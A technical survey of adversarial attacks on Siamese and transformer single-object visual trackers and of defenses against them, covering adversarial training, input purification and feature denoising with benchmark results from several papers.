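# Adversarial Training and Input Purification Defenses for Single-Object Visual Trackers

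## How single-object trackers work and how small perturbations mislead them

Single-object tracking is the computer-vision task of following one object through a video. A person or another program draws a box around the object in the first frame, and the tracker reports a box for the same object in every later frame. The object can be anything, whereas a detector learns to find a fixed list of categories such as cars and pedestrians. The tracker has to work from a single example of its target. Drones, self-driving cars and surveillance systems use these trackers.

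Modern trackers are deep neural networks, which small changes to the input can mislead. In 2013 researchers found that an attacker can use an image classifier's own network to compute a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier give a different output. Since 2019 several groups have built similar attacks on trackers, in which the video looks the same to a viewer but the tracker's box slides off the target. Defenses came later and are few. *LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) sorts defenses for classifiers into adversarial training, which retrains the network on perturbed inputs, and preprocessing, which cleans the input before it reaches the network. Researchers have tried both on trackers, and have also tried to repair the features inside the network.

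### From the first frame to the next crop

Most of the attack and defense papers test a Siamese tracker, usually SiamRPN++ (2019). *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes its steps. In the first frame, the tracker cuts out a patch containing the marked object and a margin of background, and resizes it to 127 by 127 pixels. This patch, the template, stays the same for the whole video. In each later frame, the tracker cuts out a larger patch, the search region, and resizes it to 255 by 255 pixels. Objects seldom move far between neighboring frames, so the tracker does not scan the whole image. It centers the search region on the position it predicted in the previous frame and scales the region with the size of the predicted box.

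Both patches then pass through the same feature network with shared weights, hence the name "Siamese". In the version most relevant here, the network is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. It turns each patch into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe what the image contains at each place. The tracker slides the template's features across those of the search region, channel by channel, and records how well they match at each place, an operation called depthwise correlation.

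Two output branches work from the result. The classification branch produces a map of scores for how likely each place is to hold the target rather than background. The regression branch produces four numbers for each place: two shift the center of the box, and two change its width and height. The tracker picks the place with the highest classification score, applies the four numbers it finds there, and so obtains the box for this frame. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, condense all this into one line, in which z is the template, xᵢ the search region of frame i, f the network and the two M's the output maps:

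(Mᵢ^cls, Mᵢ^reg) = f(z, xᵢ)

The box from frame i then determines where the program cuts the search region for frame i+1.

Other trackers change parts of this loop. Online-updating trackers change their model while they run. RT-MDNet, for example, collects patches from past frames, labels them as target or background using its own predictions, and retrains its classifier on them. This helps when the target's appearance changes, but wrong predictions can end up in the training data. Transformer trackers, which have led accuracy benchmarks since about 2022, replace the sliding match with attention. The network divides the template and search patches into small tiles and updates the features of each search tile using those of every template tile, often over many layers rather than in a single matching step. Most transformer trackers still crop around the last predicted box.

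### How one wrong box leads to the next

A tracker's error in one frame can carry into the next because the tracker searches for the target in a crop centered on its last predicted box, whereas a classifier handles each photograph separately. *STA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a common cropping rule that adds a margin of (width + height)/4 on every side of the target. For a stationary target of 100 by 100 pixels centered at horizontal position 500, the margin is 50 pixels. The template then covers 200 pixels of the frame, and the search region, at the same scale, covers about 400, or 200 on either side of its center. If an attack pushes the predicted box 40 pixels further right in every frame, the search region moves with it, away from the target.

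| Frame | Search region covers | Predicted center | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300–700 | 540 | 40 |
| 3 | 340–740 | 580 | 80 |
| 4 | 380–780 | 620 | 120 |
| 5 | 420–820 | 660 | 160 |
| 6 | 460–860 | 700 | 200 |
| 7 | 500–900 | 740 | 240 |
| 8 | 540–940 | 780 | 280 |
| 9 | 580–980 | | |

The overlap between the predicted and true boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) is still 0.43 in frame 2 but falls to zero by frame 4. Half the target lies outside the search region in frame 7, and all of it does in frame 9. Even if the attacker stopped then, the tracker would have no way to find the target, since it only examines the search region. If the attacker had stopped after frame 2, the target would have been 40 pixels off center in the next search region, and the tracker would probably have recovered.

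Siamese trackers also make recovery harder by lowering scores far from the center of the search region, which helps keep the box from jumping to a similar-looking object at the edge. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the final score is (1 − c)·s + c·[0.5 + 0.5·cos(2πd/(M − 1))], where s is the raw score, d the distance from the center, M the size of the score map and c the weight of the penalty. With c = 0.3 and a map 25 cells wide, a target at the center with a raw score of 0.8 gets a final score of 0.86. If earlier errors have left it nine cells off center, roughly its position after three of the pushes above, the same raw score gives a final score of 0.60. A patch of background now at the center, with a raw score of only 0.5, gets 0.65, so the tracker chooses it instead. An attack can therefore succeed by narrowing the gap between the raw scores, without raising the background's above the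 target's, because the penalty grows as the target drifts outward.

Errors in predicted size also affect later frames. If the predicted box shrinks by a fifth, so does the next search region, from about 400 pixels to 320, and the target appears larger in the crop than in the template. Trackers smooth their size estimates, which slows this effect but doesn't prevent it.

### What the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change

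In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the tracker, including its architecture and every trained weight, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has limited knowledge or none and has to work from the tracker's outputs or from a different model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows about a defense and targets the tracker and defense together. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, write the white-box problem for trackers as a search for two perturbations, one for the template and one for the search image, that make the output match a box the attacker chooses. Each perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The norm ‖δ‖ usually measures the largest change to any single pixel.

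A computed perturbation can harm a tracker much more than random noise of the same magnitude. In *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared the two on DaSiamRPN, a relative of SiamRPN++, allowing changes of at most 10 on the usual 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. Random noise lowered the tracker's expected average overlap on VOT2018, a score explained below, from 0.380 to 0.223, while the computed perturbation lowered it to 0.097.

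However, the papers do not use the same perturbation budget. Yan and colleagues set no hard limit and penalize the size of the perturbation during training, while *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports an average change per pixel of about 1 to 1.7 in its untargeted tests. A ranking of these attacks therefore depends on the settings each paper chose, and is little evidence of which attack would be strongest at equal perturbation size.

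### The five attacks that defenses have to withstand

**RTAA**, named for the initials of Jia, Ma and colleagues' title, is a white-box attack on the search region. In every frame, it optimizes a perturbation by following the gradient of the tracker's loss toward a reversed classification label and a randomly shifted and rescaled box. The optimization starts from the previous frame's perturbation.

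**SPARK** also optimizes on the search region with white-box access, but it keeps the previous perturbations and adds only a small correction for each new frame. Neighboring frames look alike, so two optimization steps are enough for most frames, and the attack starts over with ten steps every thirtieth frame. It can push the box off the target (an untargeted attack) or steer it along a path the attacker chooses (a targeted attack).

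**CSA**, the cooling-shrinking attack of Yan and colleagues, trains a generator network in advance, with white-box access to SiamRPN++, to lower the classification scores where the target is and to shrink the predicted box. The trained generator then produces a perturbation in a single pass, which takes under 9 milliseconds for a search region and under 3 for the template.

**DFA** likewise relies on a trained attack model. According to Wu, Yu and colleagues, the perturbation shrinks the difference between target and background in the tracker's feature space, making them harder to distinguish in the matching step. They test it on the template, the search region and both together.

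Jia, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced **IoU Attack**, the only black-box method of the five. IoU stands for intersection over union, the overlap measure used above. The attack repeatedly queries the tracker with random noise patterns added to the current frame, keeps the pattern whose predicted box overlaps least with the boxes the tracker gave on the clean current and previous frames, and then adds a little more noise. It stops when the overlap falls below a threshold or the noise reaches its limit.

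Attacking the search region harms a tracker more than attacking the template, as Yan and colleagues found on the OTB100 benchmark. Perturbing only the template lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ from 0.696 to 0.527, perturbing only the search regions lowered it to 0.349, and perturbing both lowered it to 0.324. This is probably because the attacker can perturb the template only once but the search region in every frame.

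Attacks also depend heavily on knowing the exact model. The CSA generator, trained against SiamRPN++, cut that tracker's success on the LaSOT benchmark from 0.496 to 0.180, but it cut the success of DiMP, an online-updating tracker with a different design, only from 0.559 to 0.492. Lacking only the template weakened the SPARK attack less. Guo and colleagues ran it without the template by guessing that the object nearest the center of the first frame was the target. The attack still reduced the precision of a small SiamRPN tracker by 71.0 points, compared with 78.9 with the true template.

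The evidence is mixed on whether online updating helps a tracker adapt to an attack. Guo and colleagues applied SPARK perturbations to SiamRPN with and without online updating. With ResNet-50, the updating version lost 37.1 points of precision and the fixed version lost 29.8, a difference they attribute to updates from corrupted predictions. With AlexNet, a smaller network, the two versions lost almost the same amount. RT-MDNet, which updates online, held up somewhat better under RTAA than DaSiamRPN, which does not. However, RT-MDNet has no regression branch to attack, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of updating.

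### Benchmarks and scores

Research on these trackers often uses five sets of test videos. OTB100 has 100 videos of varied scenes. UAV123 has 123 videos filmed by drones at low altitude, with more than 110,000 frames in total. LaSOT has much longer videos, 280 of which are for testing. VOT2018, which has 60 videos, and VOT2019 come from two editions of a yearly tracking competition.

On OTB100, UAV123 and LaSOT, the tracker starts once and runs to the end of the video without being reset. Precision is the share of frames in which the predicted center lies within 20 pixels of the true one. Success is the share of frames in which the predicted box overlaps the true box by more than a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 (the area under the curve). Papers often report normalized precision on LaSOT, which scales the center error by the size of the target.

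In the VOT competition, by contrast, the software restarts the tracker after it loses the target. VOT reports accuracy (the average overlap while the tracker is on the target), robustness (how often the tracker needed a restart, so lower is better) and expected average overlap, or EAO, which combines the two. Because each restart puts the box back on the target, accuracy alone can hide the damage an attack does. When Jia, Ma and colleagues attacked DaSiamRPN on VOT2018, accuracy fell only from 0.585 to 0.536, while robustness worsened from 0.272 to 1.447.

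Chen and colleagues measured the undefended SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 under four of the five attacks:

| Attack | OTB100 precision (%) | UAV123 precision (%) | VOT2019 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 79.5 | 0.277 |
| RTAA | 32.7 | 41.2 | 0.080 |
| CSA | 47.2 | 46.5 | 0.089 |
| SPARK | 69.8 | 40.8 | 0.079 |
| IoU Attack | 75.9 | 70.5 | 0.153 |

IoU Attack does the least damage on all three sets, which is unsurprising because it uses only the predicted boxes. SPARK looks mild on OTB100 but is as damaging as RTAA on the other two sets, so withstanding SPARK on OTB100 alone is a fairly easy test for a defense. Chen and colleagues ran SPARK in its targeted form, which has to move the box along a set path. This may explain some of the difference from Guo and colleagues' own untargeted results.

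Scores for the same tracker also vary between papers. The clean EAO of SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 is 0.414 in Yan and colleagues' tests and 0.352 in those of Wu, Yu and colleagues, and its clean precision on OTB100 ranges from 87.8 in Guo and colleagues' tests to 91.4. These gaps are larger than some of the improvements that defense papers report, so comparing a defended score with a clean score from a different paper says little about the defense.

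A more useful measure is the recovered share, the part of the damage that a defense undoes:

recovered share = (defended score − attacked score) / (clean undefended score − attacked score)

CSA lowers the tracker's score on OTB100 from 91.4 to 47.2. If a defense raised it to 80.0, it would recover 32.8 of the 44.2 lost points, a recovered share of 74%. A share of 0 means that the defense had no effect, a negative share that it made matters worse, and a share above 100% that the defended tracker under attack scored higher than the undefended tracker on clean video. The share is unstable when the attack is weak. On OTB100, recovering three more points raises it by 5 percentage points under RTAA but by 19 under IoU Attack, because IoU Attack removed only 15.5 points. The share also doesn't measure any loss on clean video, which needs a separate figure.

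### Why defenses for image classifiers do not carry over directly

Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that trackers need their own defenses, partly because Guo and colleagues found that attacks designed for classifiers transfer poorly to trackers. That finding is weaker than it sounds. FGSM, the simplest classifier attack, takes a single gradient step and lowered the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100 by only 4.5 points. But BIM, which repeats that step, lowered it by 27.0 points once Guo and colleagues had rewritten its objective for a tracker, close to the 29.8 points for SPARK. Even if attacks did transfer poorly, that would not show that defenses do too. The structure of the tracking task is a better argument for separate defenses.

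Unlike a classifier, a tracker has two inputs, a template and a search region, which must match each other. A cleaning step that alters only the search region can weaken the match even on unattacked video. The template needs cleaning only once, while the search region needs it in every frame. However, a perturbation that survives in the template affects every later frame.

Defenses for classifiers protect a label, but a tracker also has to predict four box coordinates accurately. Jia, Ma and colleagues attacked the classification and regression branches of DaSiamRPN separately and together on OTB100. Attacking regression did more harm than attacking classification, and attacking both did the most. A defense that protects only the classification scores would leave the tracker open to the more damaging regression attack.

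A tracker processes each frame as it arrives, so a defense cannot clean the video as a whole. It has to act on the current frame, and any error it lets through shifts the next crop. Earlier frames show the same scene moments before and could help, but classifier defenses don't use them because they are built for single images. The attacker may also have perturbed those earlier frames, so they may not always help.

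A classifier defense can often be slow, whereas video at 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame for the tracker and the defense together. Adversarial training adds no step at run time because it changes only the weights, but it requires retraining a network with two inputs and two outputs, and repeating the work for every new tracker.

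## Retraining the tracker on adversarial examples

Ordinary training shows a tracker clean pairs of template and search region and adjusts the weights until the predicted boxes match the true ones. Adversarial training first changes the pixels of each pair, within a fixed limit, to make the tracker perform badly, and then adjusts the weights on the changed pair. This takes longer and usually lowers accuracy on clean video.

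### The min-max objective for a tracker

Wu and colleagues trace the objective of adversarial training to Madry and colleagues' 2017 work on image classifiers. For a tracker with weights θ, it looks like this:

min over θ of the average over training pairs of [ max over δz, δx of L(f_θ(z + δz, x + δx), y) ], with ‖δz‖ ≤ ε and ‖δx‖ ≤ ε

The inner problem is to find perturbations δz of the template z and δx of the search region x that maximize the loss L. The outer problem is to find weights that minimize this worst-case loss. Setting δz to zero limits the perturbation to the search region, and setting δx to zero limits it to the template. The weights here are the tracker's own, whereas Wu and colleagues use the objective to train a filter in front of a tracker whose weights stay fixed.

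The loss is a weighted sum of the classification and regression losses, L = L_cls + λ·L_reg, where λ sets their relative weight. L_cls is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the tracker assigns a low probability to the correct class. L_reg is the smooth L1 loss on the four box parameters, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones.

The labels y come from the true box, which a person has drawn in every training frame. SiamRPN++ compares that box with a grid of reference boxes called anchors. An anchor usually counts as target if its overlap with the true box (intersection over union) is more than 0.6 and as background if it is less than 0.3, and training ignores those in between. For example, an anchor of 64 by 64 pixels centered at (127, 127) in the search region and a true box 80 pixels wide and 64 high centered at (135, 127) overlap by 0.8, so the classification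 label is "target". The regression label consists of the corrections that would turn the anchor into the true box: a shift of 8/64 = 0.125 anchor widths to the right, no vertical shift, a width change of ln(80/64) = 0.223 and no height change. An anchor of the same size 64 pixels further right overlaps the true box by only 0.125 and gets the label "background".

One training step then runs as follows:

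1. The training program takes two frames from one video and uses the true boxes to cut a template from one and a search region from the other.
2. It computes the labels from the true box in the search region.
3. It runs the tracker on the pair and computes how the loss would change with each pixel, holding the weights fixed.
4. It changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, by no more than ε. Some methods repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
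5. It runs the tracker on the perturbed pair with the same labels and updates the weights to lower the loss.

Adversarial examples keep their original labels because the perturbation doesn't move the object. An attacker working on live video has no labels after the first frame, because nobody marks the true box. RTAA instead treats the tracker's own result from the previous frame as the correct label (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*).

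### One gradient step or several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the inner problem approximately, with a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by the whole budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, a value of 120 becomes 110 or 130. Wu and colleagues use a variant called Fast-AT, which starts from random noise within the budget and takes the FGSM step from there. Their published algorithm does not trim the result back to the budget, so a pixel that starts at +0.8ε and moves up ends at +1.8ε.

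Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient after each one and trims the total back to the budget whenever it goes over:

δ_{m+1} = trim_ε(δ_m + α · sign(∇ₓL at x + δ_m))

Jia and colleagues use the same kind of update in their attack, setting α to ε/M for M steps so that the steps together cannot add more than ε.

A made-up example shows why several small steps can find a more damaging perturbation than one large step. Suppose the loss depends on the change δ in a single pixel value as 5 − (δ − 4)²/16, and the budget is 10. At δ = 0 the loss is 4 and rising, so FGSM jumps to δ = 10, where the loss is only 2.75, lower than with no attack. Four steps of 2.5 go to 2.5, 5, back to 2.5 and to 5 again, where the loss is 4.94, close to its maximum of 5. A network trained only on FGSM examples could learn a loss of this shape, doing well on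 those examples but staying vulnerable to smaller changes.

PGD is slower than FGSM because ten steps plus the weight update take eleven passes through the network, whereas FGSM takes two. Chen and colleagues timed RTAA, which also takes ten steps, at 215 milliseconds per frame on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, compared with 16 milliseconds for the tracking itself.

A pretrained generator such as CSA's is much faster, at 4 milliseconds. But if the generator stays fixed during training, it no longer solves the inner problem, because the network's weights keep changing while the perturbations are still designed for the weights the generator was trained to attack. FGSM and PGD avoid this by computing perturbations against the network's current weights.

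### Choices that classifiers do not pose

A tracker has two inputs and two outputs, so the designer has to decide which input to perturb and which output branch to attack. The designer also has to decide whether to train on more than one frame at a time.

Attacking both the classification and regression branches is the natural default, since this harmed tracking most in Jia and colleagues' 2020 tests. However, the two branches' summed loss is only a proxy for tracking error. The tracker uses the regression output only where the classification score is highest, so a perturbation can raise the regression loss at many other locations without moving the final box.

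The choice of loss may matter less for training than for attacking. Wu and colleagues trained their filter with the joint loss and with each branch's loss alone, and tested it on OTB100 under CSA perturbations of both inputs. The filter raised the tracker's success from 0.324 to 0.559 with the joint loss, 0.550 with the classification loss alone and 0.545 with the regression loss alone. The differences between losses are small, but they come from only one attack and from a filter rather than a retrained tracker.

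Which input to perturb during training depends on the attacks the defender expects. Training on a clean template and a perturbed search region matches RTAA, SPARK and IoU Attack, whereas CSA and DFA can also perturb the template. Perturbing both inputs covers all of these attacks but makes training harder, because the inner step has more ways to break the match. The two inputs share one feature network, so adapting its weights to perturbed search regions also changes the features of a clean template.

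Training on single pairs doesn't capture how errors build up across frames. Training crops each search region around the true box, usually with a random shift, so the network never trains on a crop displaced by its own earlier errors. RTAA and SPARK exploit this by carrying perturbations over from one frame to the next.

Even if adversarial training reduced the attacker's push in the earlier stationary-target example from 40 pixels per frame to 10, an attacker who could keep pushing in the same direction would still leave the target entirely outside the search region after 25 frames. That is less than a second of video at 30 frames per second. Training on whole attacked clips would address this directly, but with ten-frame clips and ten gradient steps per frame, each weight update would need 110 passes through the network instead of 11.

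### What fine-tuning recovered

The most detailed results for retrained trackers come from Chen and colleagues, who used them as baselines for LRR, their own defense, which cleans frames before tracking. They fine-tuned two trained SiamRPN++ trackers, one with ResNet-50 and one with the much smaller MobileNetV2, on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. They generated the adversarial examples with FGSM, PGD or the CSA generator, producing six fine-tuned trackers, and tested each under RTAA, IoU Attack, CSA and SPARK on OTB100, UAV123 and VOT2019.

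The table shows the ResNet-50 tracker's precision on OTB100 in percent, with the recovered share in brackets. The undefended tracker's clean precision is 91.4.

| Fine-tuned on | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| FGSM examples | 53.5 (35%) | 77.6 (11%) | 60.7 (31%) | 69.6 (−1%) |
| PGD examples | 50.2 (30%) | 76.8 (6%) | 62.3 (34%) | 61.0 (−41%) |
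| CSA examples | 52.2 (33%) | 77.2 (8%) | 80.9 (76%) | 65.1 (−22%) |

Each of the three kinds of training recovered about a third of the precision lost under RTAA, but the tracker was still wrong in nearly half of all frames. Training on CSA examples worked well against CSA itself, but no kind of training helped against SPARK.

FGSM training made the tracker somewhat more resistant to SPARK, but the loss of accuracy on clean video canceled out the gain. SPARK lowered the undefended tracker's score by 21.6 points and the FGSM-trained tracker's by only 15.5, but the FGSM-trained tracker's clean score was already 6.3 points lower, at 85.1. PGD training lowered the clean score by 9.6 points and reduced the drop from SPARK by less than one point.

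Results on the other two benchmarks were similar, though some effects differed greatly in size. On UAV123, the ResNet-50 tracker trained on CSA examples reached a precision of 74.2 under CSA, a recovered share of 84%, but its recovered share on VOT2019 was only 34%. Under RTAA, none of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 trackers scored above 0.100 on VOT2019, where the undefended tracker scored 0.080 under attack and 0.277 on clean video. PGD training helped most on UAV123, raising precision from 41.2 to 55.6 under RTAA and from 46.5 to 68.8 under CSA.

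Training worsened results more often with MobileNetV2. The next table shows in bold the precision scores that are lower than the undefended tracker's under the same attack.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | Nothing | 25.6 | 67.8 | 40.9 | 32.2 |
| OTB100 | FGSM examples | 35.6 | 72.6 | 63.1 | **30.1** |
| OTB100 | PGD examples | 34.9 | 72.0 | 73.0 | **23.9** |
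| OTB100 | CSA examples | 34.2 | **60.2** | 76.6 | 35.7 |
| UAV123 | Nothing | 39.3 | 66.2 | 42.2 | 22.5 |
| UAV123 | FGSM examples | 39.3 | 67.1 | 64.1 | **21.6** |
| UAV123 | PGD examples | **36.7** | 67.7 | 71.3 | **18.7** |
| UAV123 | CSA examples | 43.4 | **56.4** | 70.9 | **14.8** |

Training on CSA examples made the MobileNetV2 tracker more vulnerable to IoU Attack on all three benchmarks. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of this. On VOT2019 its clean score barely changed, from 0.267 to 0.263, but its score under IoU Attack fell from 0.125 to 0.097.

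The fine-tuned tracker scored higher than the undefended one in 50 of 72 comparisons, which cover both networks, three kinds of training, four attacks and three benchmarks. It scored the same in two and lower in 20, of which 14 were under SPARK. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning was marginally successful against IoU Attack and CSA and ineffective against RTAA and SPARK. Their conclusion about RTAA seems too harsh, at least for ResNet-50 on OTB100, where fine-tuning gained 17 to 21 points under RTAA and less than two under IoU Attack.

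### Why training on one attack may not help against another

In these results, training did not always help most against attacks that resemble the training examples. RTAA, unlike CSA, works much like PGD, yet PGD training on MobileNetV2 raised OTB100 precision by only 9.3 points under RTAA, compared with 32.1 under CSA. On UAV123, PGD training protected the tracker from CSA slightly better than training on CSA examples did.

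The most likely explanation is that CSA was an easier test for a retrained tracker. Chen and colleagues used the generator released with CSA, which was trained to fool the original SiamRPN++. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a perturbation designed for the old ones may work less well. RTAA and SPARK compute new perturbations during the test. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they computed these on the original or the fine-tuned weights, but they list the tracker under attack among SPARK's inputs, which suggests the fine-tuned ones. If so, RTAA and SPARK could adapt to the retrained tracker, unlike CSA. However, retraining did not always help against CSA. On UAV123, the FGSM-trained ResNet-50 tracker scored 44.9 under CSA, slightly below the original's 46.5.

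Several other explanations are plausible, but these experiments cannot distinguish between them. One is that training lowers the loss only at the perturbations used in training. A 255 by 255 pixel search region with three color channels has 195,075 values, and a fixed generator produces only one of the perturbations the budget allows for each region.

The attacks also have different goals. A tracker trained on CSA's examples learns to find a faded target, but to resist targeted SPARK, it must also learn to reject false targets elsewhere in the crop.

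The perturbation budget could matter as well. Chen and colleagues limited RTAA to 10/255, or about 0.04 of the full pixel range, and give SPARK's limit as 0.3 without naming the scale. If 0.3 is also a fraction of the full range, SPARK could make changes nearly eight times as large, and training at a small budget would offer little protection. But Guo and colleagues reported much smaller average changes for SPARK in their own tests, so the limit may be on another scale or the attack may rarely reach it.

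### How well the baselines were tuned

Several details suggest that these baselines could have been stronger, and researchers have little reason to spend weeks improving the methods they compare with their own. Chen and colleagues do not give the perturbation budget, number of PGD steps, learning rate, training length or ratio of clean to adversarial examples for the fine-tuning. They do not report trying several values. They also do not specify whether they perturbed the template, the search region or both.

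The perturbation budget alone could change the outcome, since a tracker trained on very small perturbations has had no exposure to attacks like RTAA at 10/255. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained their filter at 2.5/255. The PGD results on OTB100 are also suspicious. PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than FGSM and is more similar to RTAA, yet PGD training protected both networks slightly less well against RTAA than FGSM training did, and it reduced clean accuracy more. The PGD settings may have been poor, or the tracker may have needed longer training to cope with harder examples.

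The baselines got less care than LRR, too. Chen and colleagues trained LRR on about 490,000 examples, which they also perturbed with FGSM, and describe its training data and design at length. LRR reached 86.9 under RTAA on OTB100, compared with 53.5 for the tracker fine-tuned on FGSM examples. But the two defenses may have been tested differently, because an attack computed on the tracker alone ignores the cleaning step in front of it, while an attack computed on the fine-tuned weights accounts for the defense.

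The baselines are still informative. Chen and colleagues averaged three trials and got gains in most comparisons, so the fine-tuning clearly had an effect. Its weakness under SPARK appeared on both networks and all three benchmarks. The results are best read as what a simple, perhaps untuned recipe achieves, and a carefully tuned one would probably do better. Differences of a fraction of a point mean little because the tables don't report the spread between trials.

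### Retraining whole trackers since 2024

Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that trackers are harder to retrain than classifiers because they are more complex. They trained their filter instead and did not test a retrained tracker for comparison. In *Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training* (2026), Wu, Yu and Liu, from the same group, did retrain the tracker, using a scheme designed for its two inputs and an added loss that keeps perturbed features close to clean ones. They report better results than earlier defenses under adaptive attacks, with a limited loss of clean accuracy. *Explainability based adversarial training method for 3D object tracking* (2026), by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, applies adversarial training to the related task of 3D tracking.

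Nobody appears to have published a full adversarial retraining of a transformer tracker for ordinary color video. One reason may be that researchers lacked suitable attacks to test it with. The *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (2024) found that existing attacks did not seriously challenge transformer trackers, and that white-box attacks built for Siamese trackers could not use a transformer tracker's gradients. *TrackPGD* (2024) introduced a white-box attack for trackers that output a mask of the target, and suggested adversarial training as future work. A few months later, *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (2024) introduced a white-box attack that needs only a single predicted box.

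The shortage of attacks, however, never fully prevented adversarial training of transformer trackers, because the inner step needs only the gradient of the tracker's training loss with respect to the pixels. Chen and colleagues also ran RTAA on ToMP-50, a tracker with transformer layers, and lowered its OTB100 precision from 90.1 to 61.8, so at least some gradient attacks carry over. Training time may be the larger obstacle, since large transformer trackers already take a long time to train once.

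In the closest published work, *Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues retrained only part of a transformer tracker that combines color and thermal video. In each training batch, they perturbed the color image in some pairs and the thermal image in the others. They froze the part that predicts the box and most of the image network, and trained small added modules, some of them guided by a text description of the target. They report performance close to that on clean inputs at perturbation strengths of 1/255 and 4/255. The larger strength is less than half the perturbation limit Chen and colleagues used for RTAA. Their stated objective minimizes the loss on perturbed inputs without an inner step that searches for the worst ones, so it is looser than the min-max objective.

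## Correcting features inside the tracker

Because a tracker matches features rather than pixels, cleaning the pixels helps only if it also restores the features. Some researchers therefore work on the features directly, by adding layers that filter them, training the network to keep them stable, or repairing them with information the attacker can't easily change. This approach began with image classifiers, and few groups have applied it to trackers.

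### How a small perturbation grows inside the network

The perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel but not the change to the features. Each unit in the first layer of a ResNet-50 adds up 147 weighted values, from 7 by 7 pixels in three color channels. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.1 and the attacker may change each value by 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 5. If the attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, the sum shifts by 59. The attacker can't do this for every unit at once, because neighboring units share pixels, but can use the gradient to find the changes that do the most harm overall. Each later layer works on features that are already wrong.

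Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, show how an attack changed a ResNet-50's features for a photograph of a digital clock. The attack changed pixel values by at most 16, and the network classified the clock as a space heater. In the middle of the network, the clean photograph activated features mainly at meaningful parts of the image, while the attacked one also activated them in irrelevant regions. They caution that this noise is hard to compare between networks, because a change in design or training also changes the magnitude of all the features.

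Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that removing most of the pixel noise may not help at all. They placed two cleaning networks in front of an image classifier and tested them on images attacked without regard to the cleaning. At a budget of 16, one network cut the average pixel difference from the original images from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. The other left a difference of 0.0360, but accuracy rose to 36.7%. Liao and colleagues explain that the classifier's layers amplify the little noise that remains. They therefore trained a cleaner to minimize the difference in features instead of pixels:

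L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

Here x is the clean image, x̂ the cleaner's output and f_l the output of the classifier's layer l. This cleaner won a 2017 competition for defenses but did poorly in a later test by Xie and colleagues. They used five attacks from the same competition and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labeled all five attacked versions correctly. The cleaner scored 0.04%, while a classifier with adversarial training scored 43.1%. Both faced perturbations twice as large as any in their training.

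Chen and colleagues considered adding a feature loss to LRR that compares each restored frame with the template, and saw no clear benefit. However, the template shows the target at an earlier moment, whereas Liao and colleagues compared two versions of the same image.

In a Siamese tracker, feature errors also pass through the matching step. If Z and X are the clean features of the template and the search region, ΔZ and ΔX the errors an attack causes, and ⋆ the sliding match, the tracker computes

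(Z + ΔZ) ⋆ (X + ΔX) = Z ⋆ X + ΔZ ⋆ X + Z ⋆ ΔX + ΔZ ⋆ ΔX

The first term on the right is the correct match, and the other three are errors. An attack on the search region alone adds the third term, while an attack on both inputs adds all three errors. Halving both feature errors would halve the second and third terms and cut the last to a quarter of its size.

### Denoising blocks between layers

Xie and colleagues put the cleaning step inside the network. They added four denoising blocks to a ResNet, one after each of its main stages, and trained the whole network on adversarial examples. The block replaces the feature at each place i with a weighted average over all places j in the map, an operation called non-local means:

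y_i = (1/C) · Σ_j w(x_i, x_j) · x_j

The weight w is larger when the features at i and j are similar, and C is a normalizing factor. In the version that worked best, the weights add up to 1. A small learned layer W then adjusts the average, and the block adds the result to the original feature to output x_i + W·y_i.

Averaging can remove real signal as well as noise. Suppose ten places have a feature value of 1 and an attack raises one of them to 5. With equal weights, the average at that place is 1.4, much closer to the correct value. But if the 5 came from a small real object, averaging would erase most of the object's signal. Adding back the original feature lets the network keep some of it. Training failed when Xie and colleagues left out this addition. Removing W lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 36.8% under a 100-step PGD attack.

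The blocks consistently improved robustness, but adversarial training contributed most of it. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the blocks raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 from 52.5% to 55.7%. Under 2,000 steps, they raised it from 39.2% to 42.6%. The attacker computed gradients through the blocks in these tests, so the gain did not depend on the attacker ignoring the defense. Blocks with the same learned layer but no averaging did worse, so the larger network does not fully explain the gain either. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.9% to 62.3%, and the blocks raised it to 65.3%.

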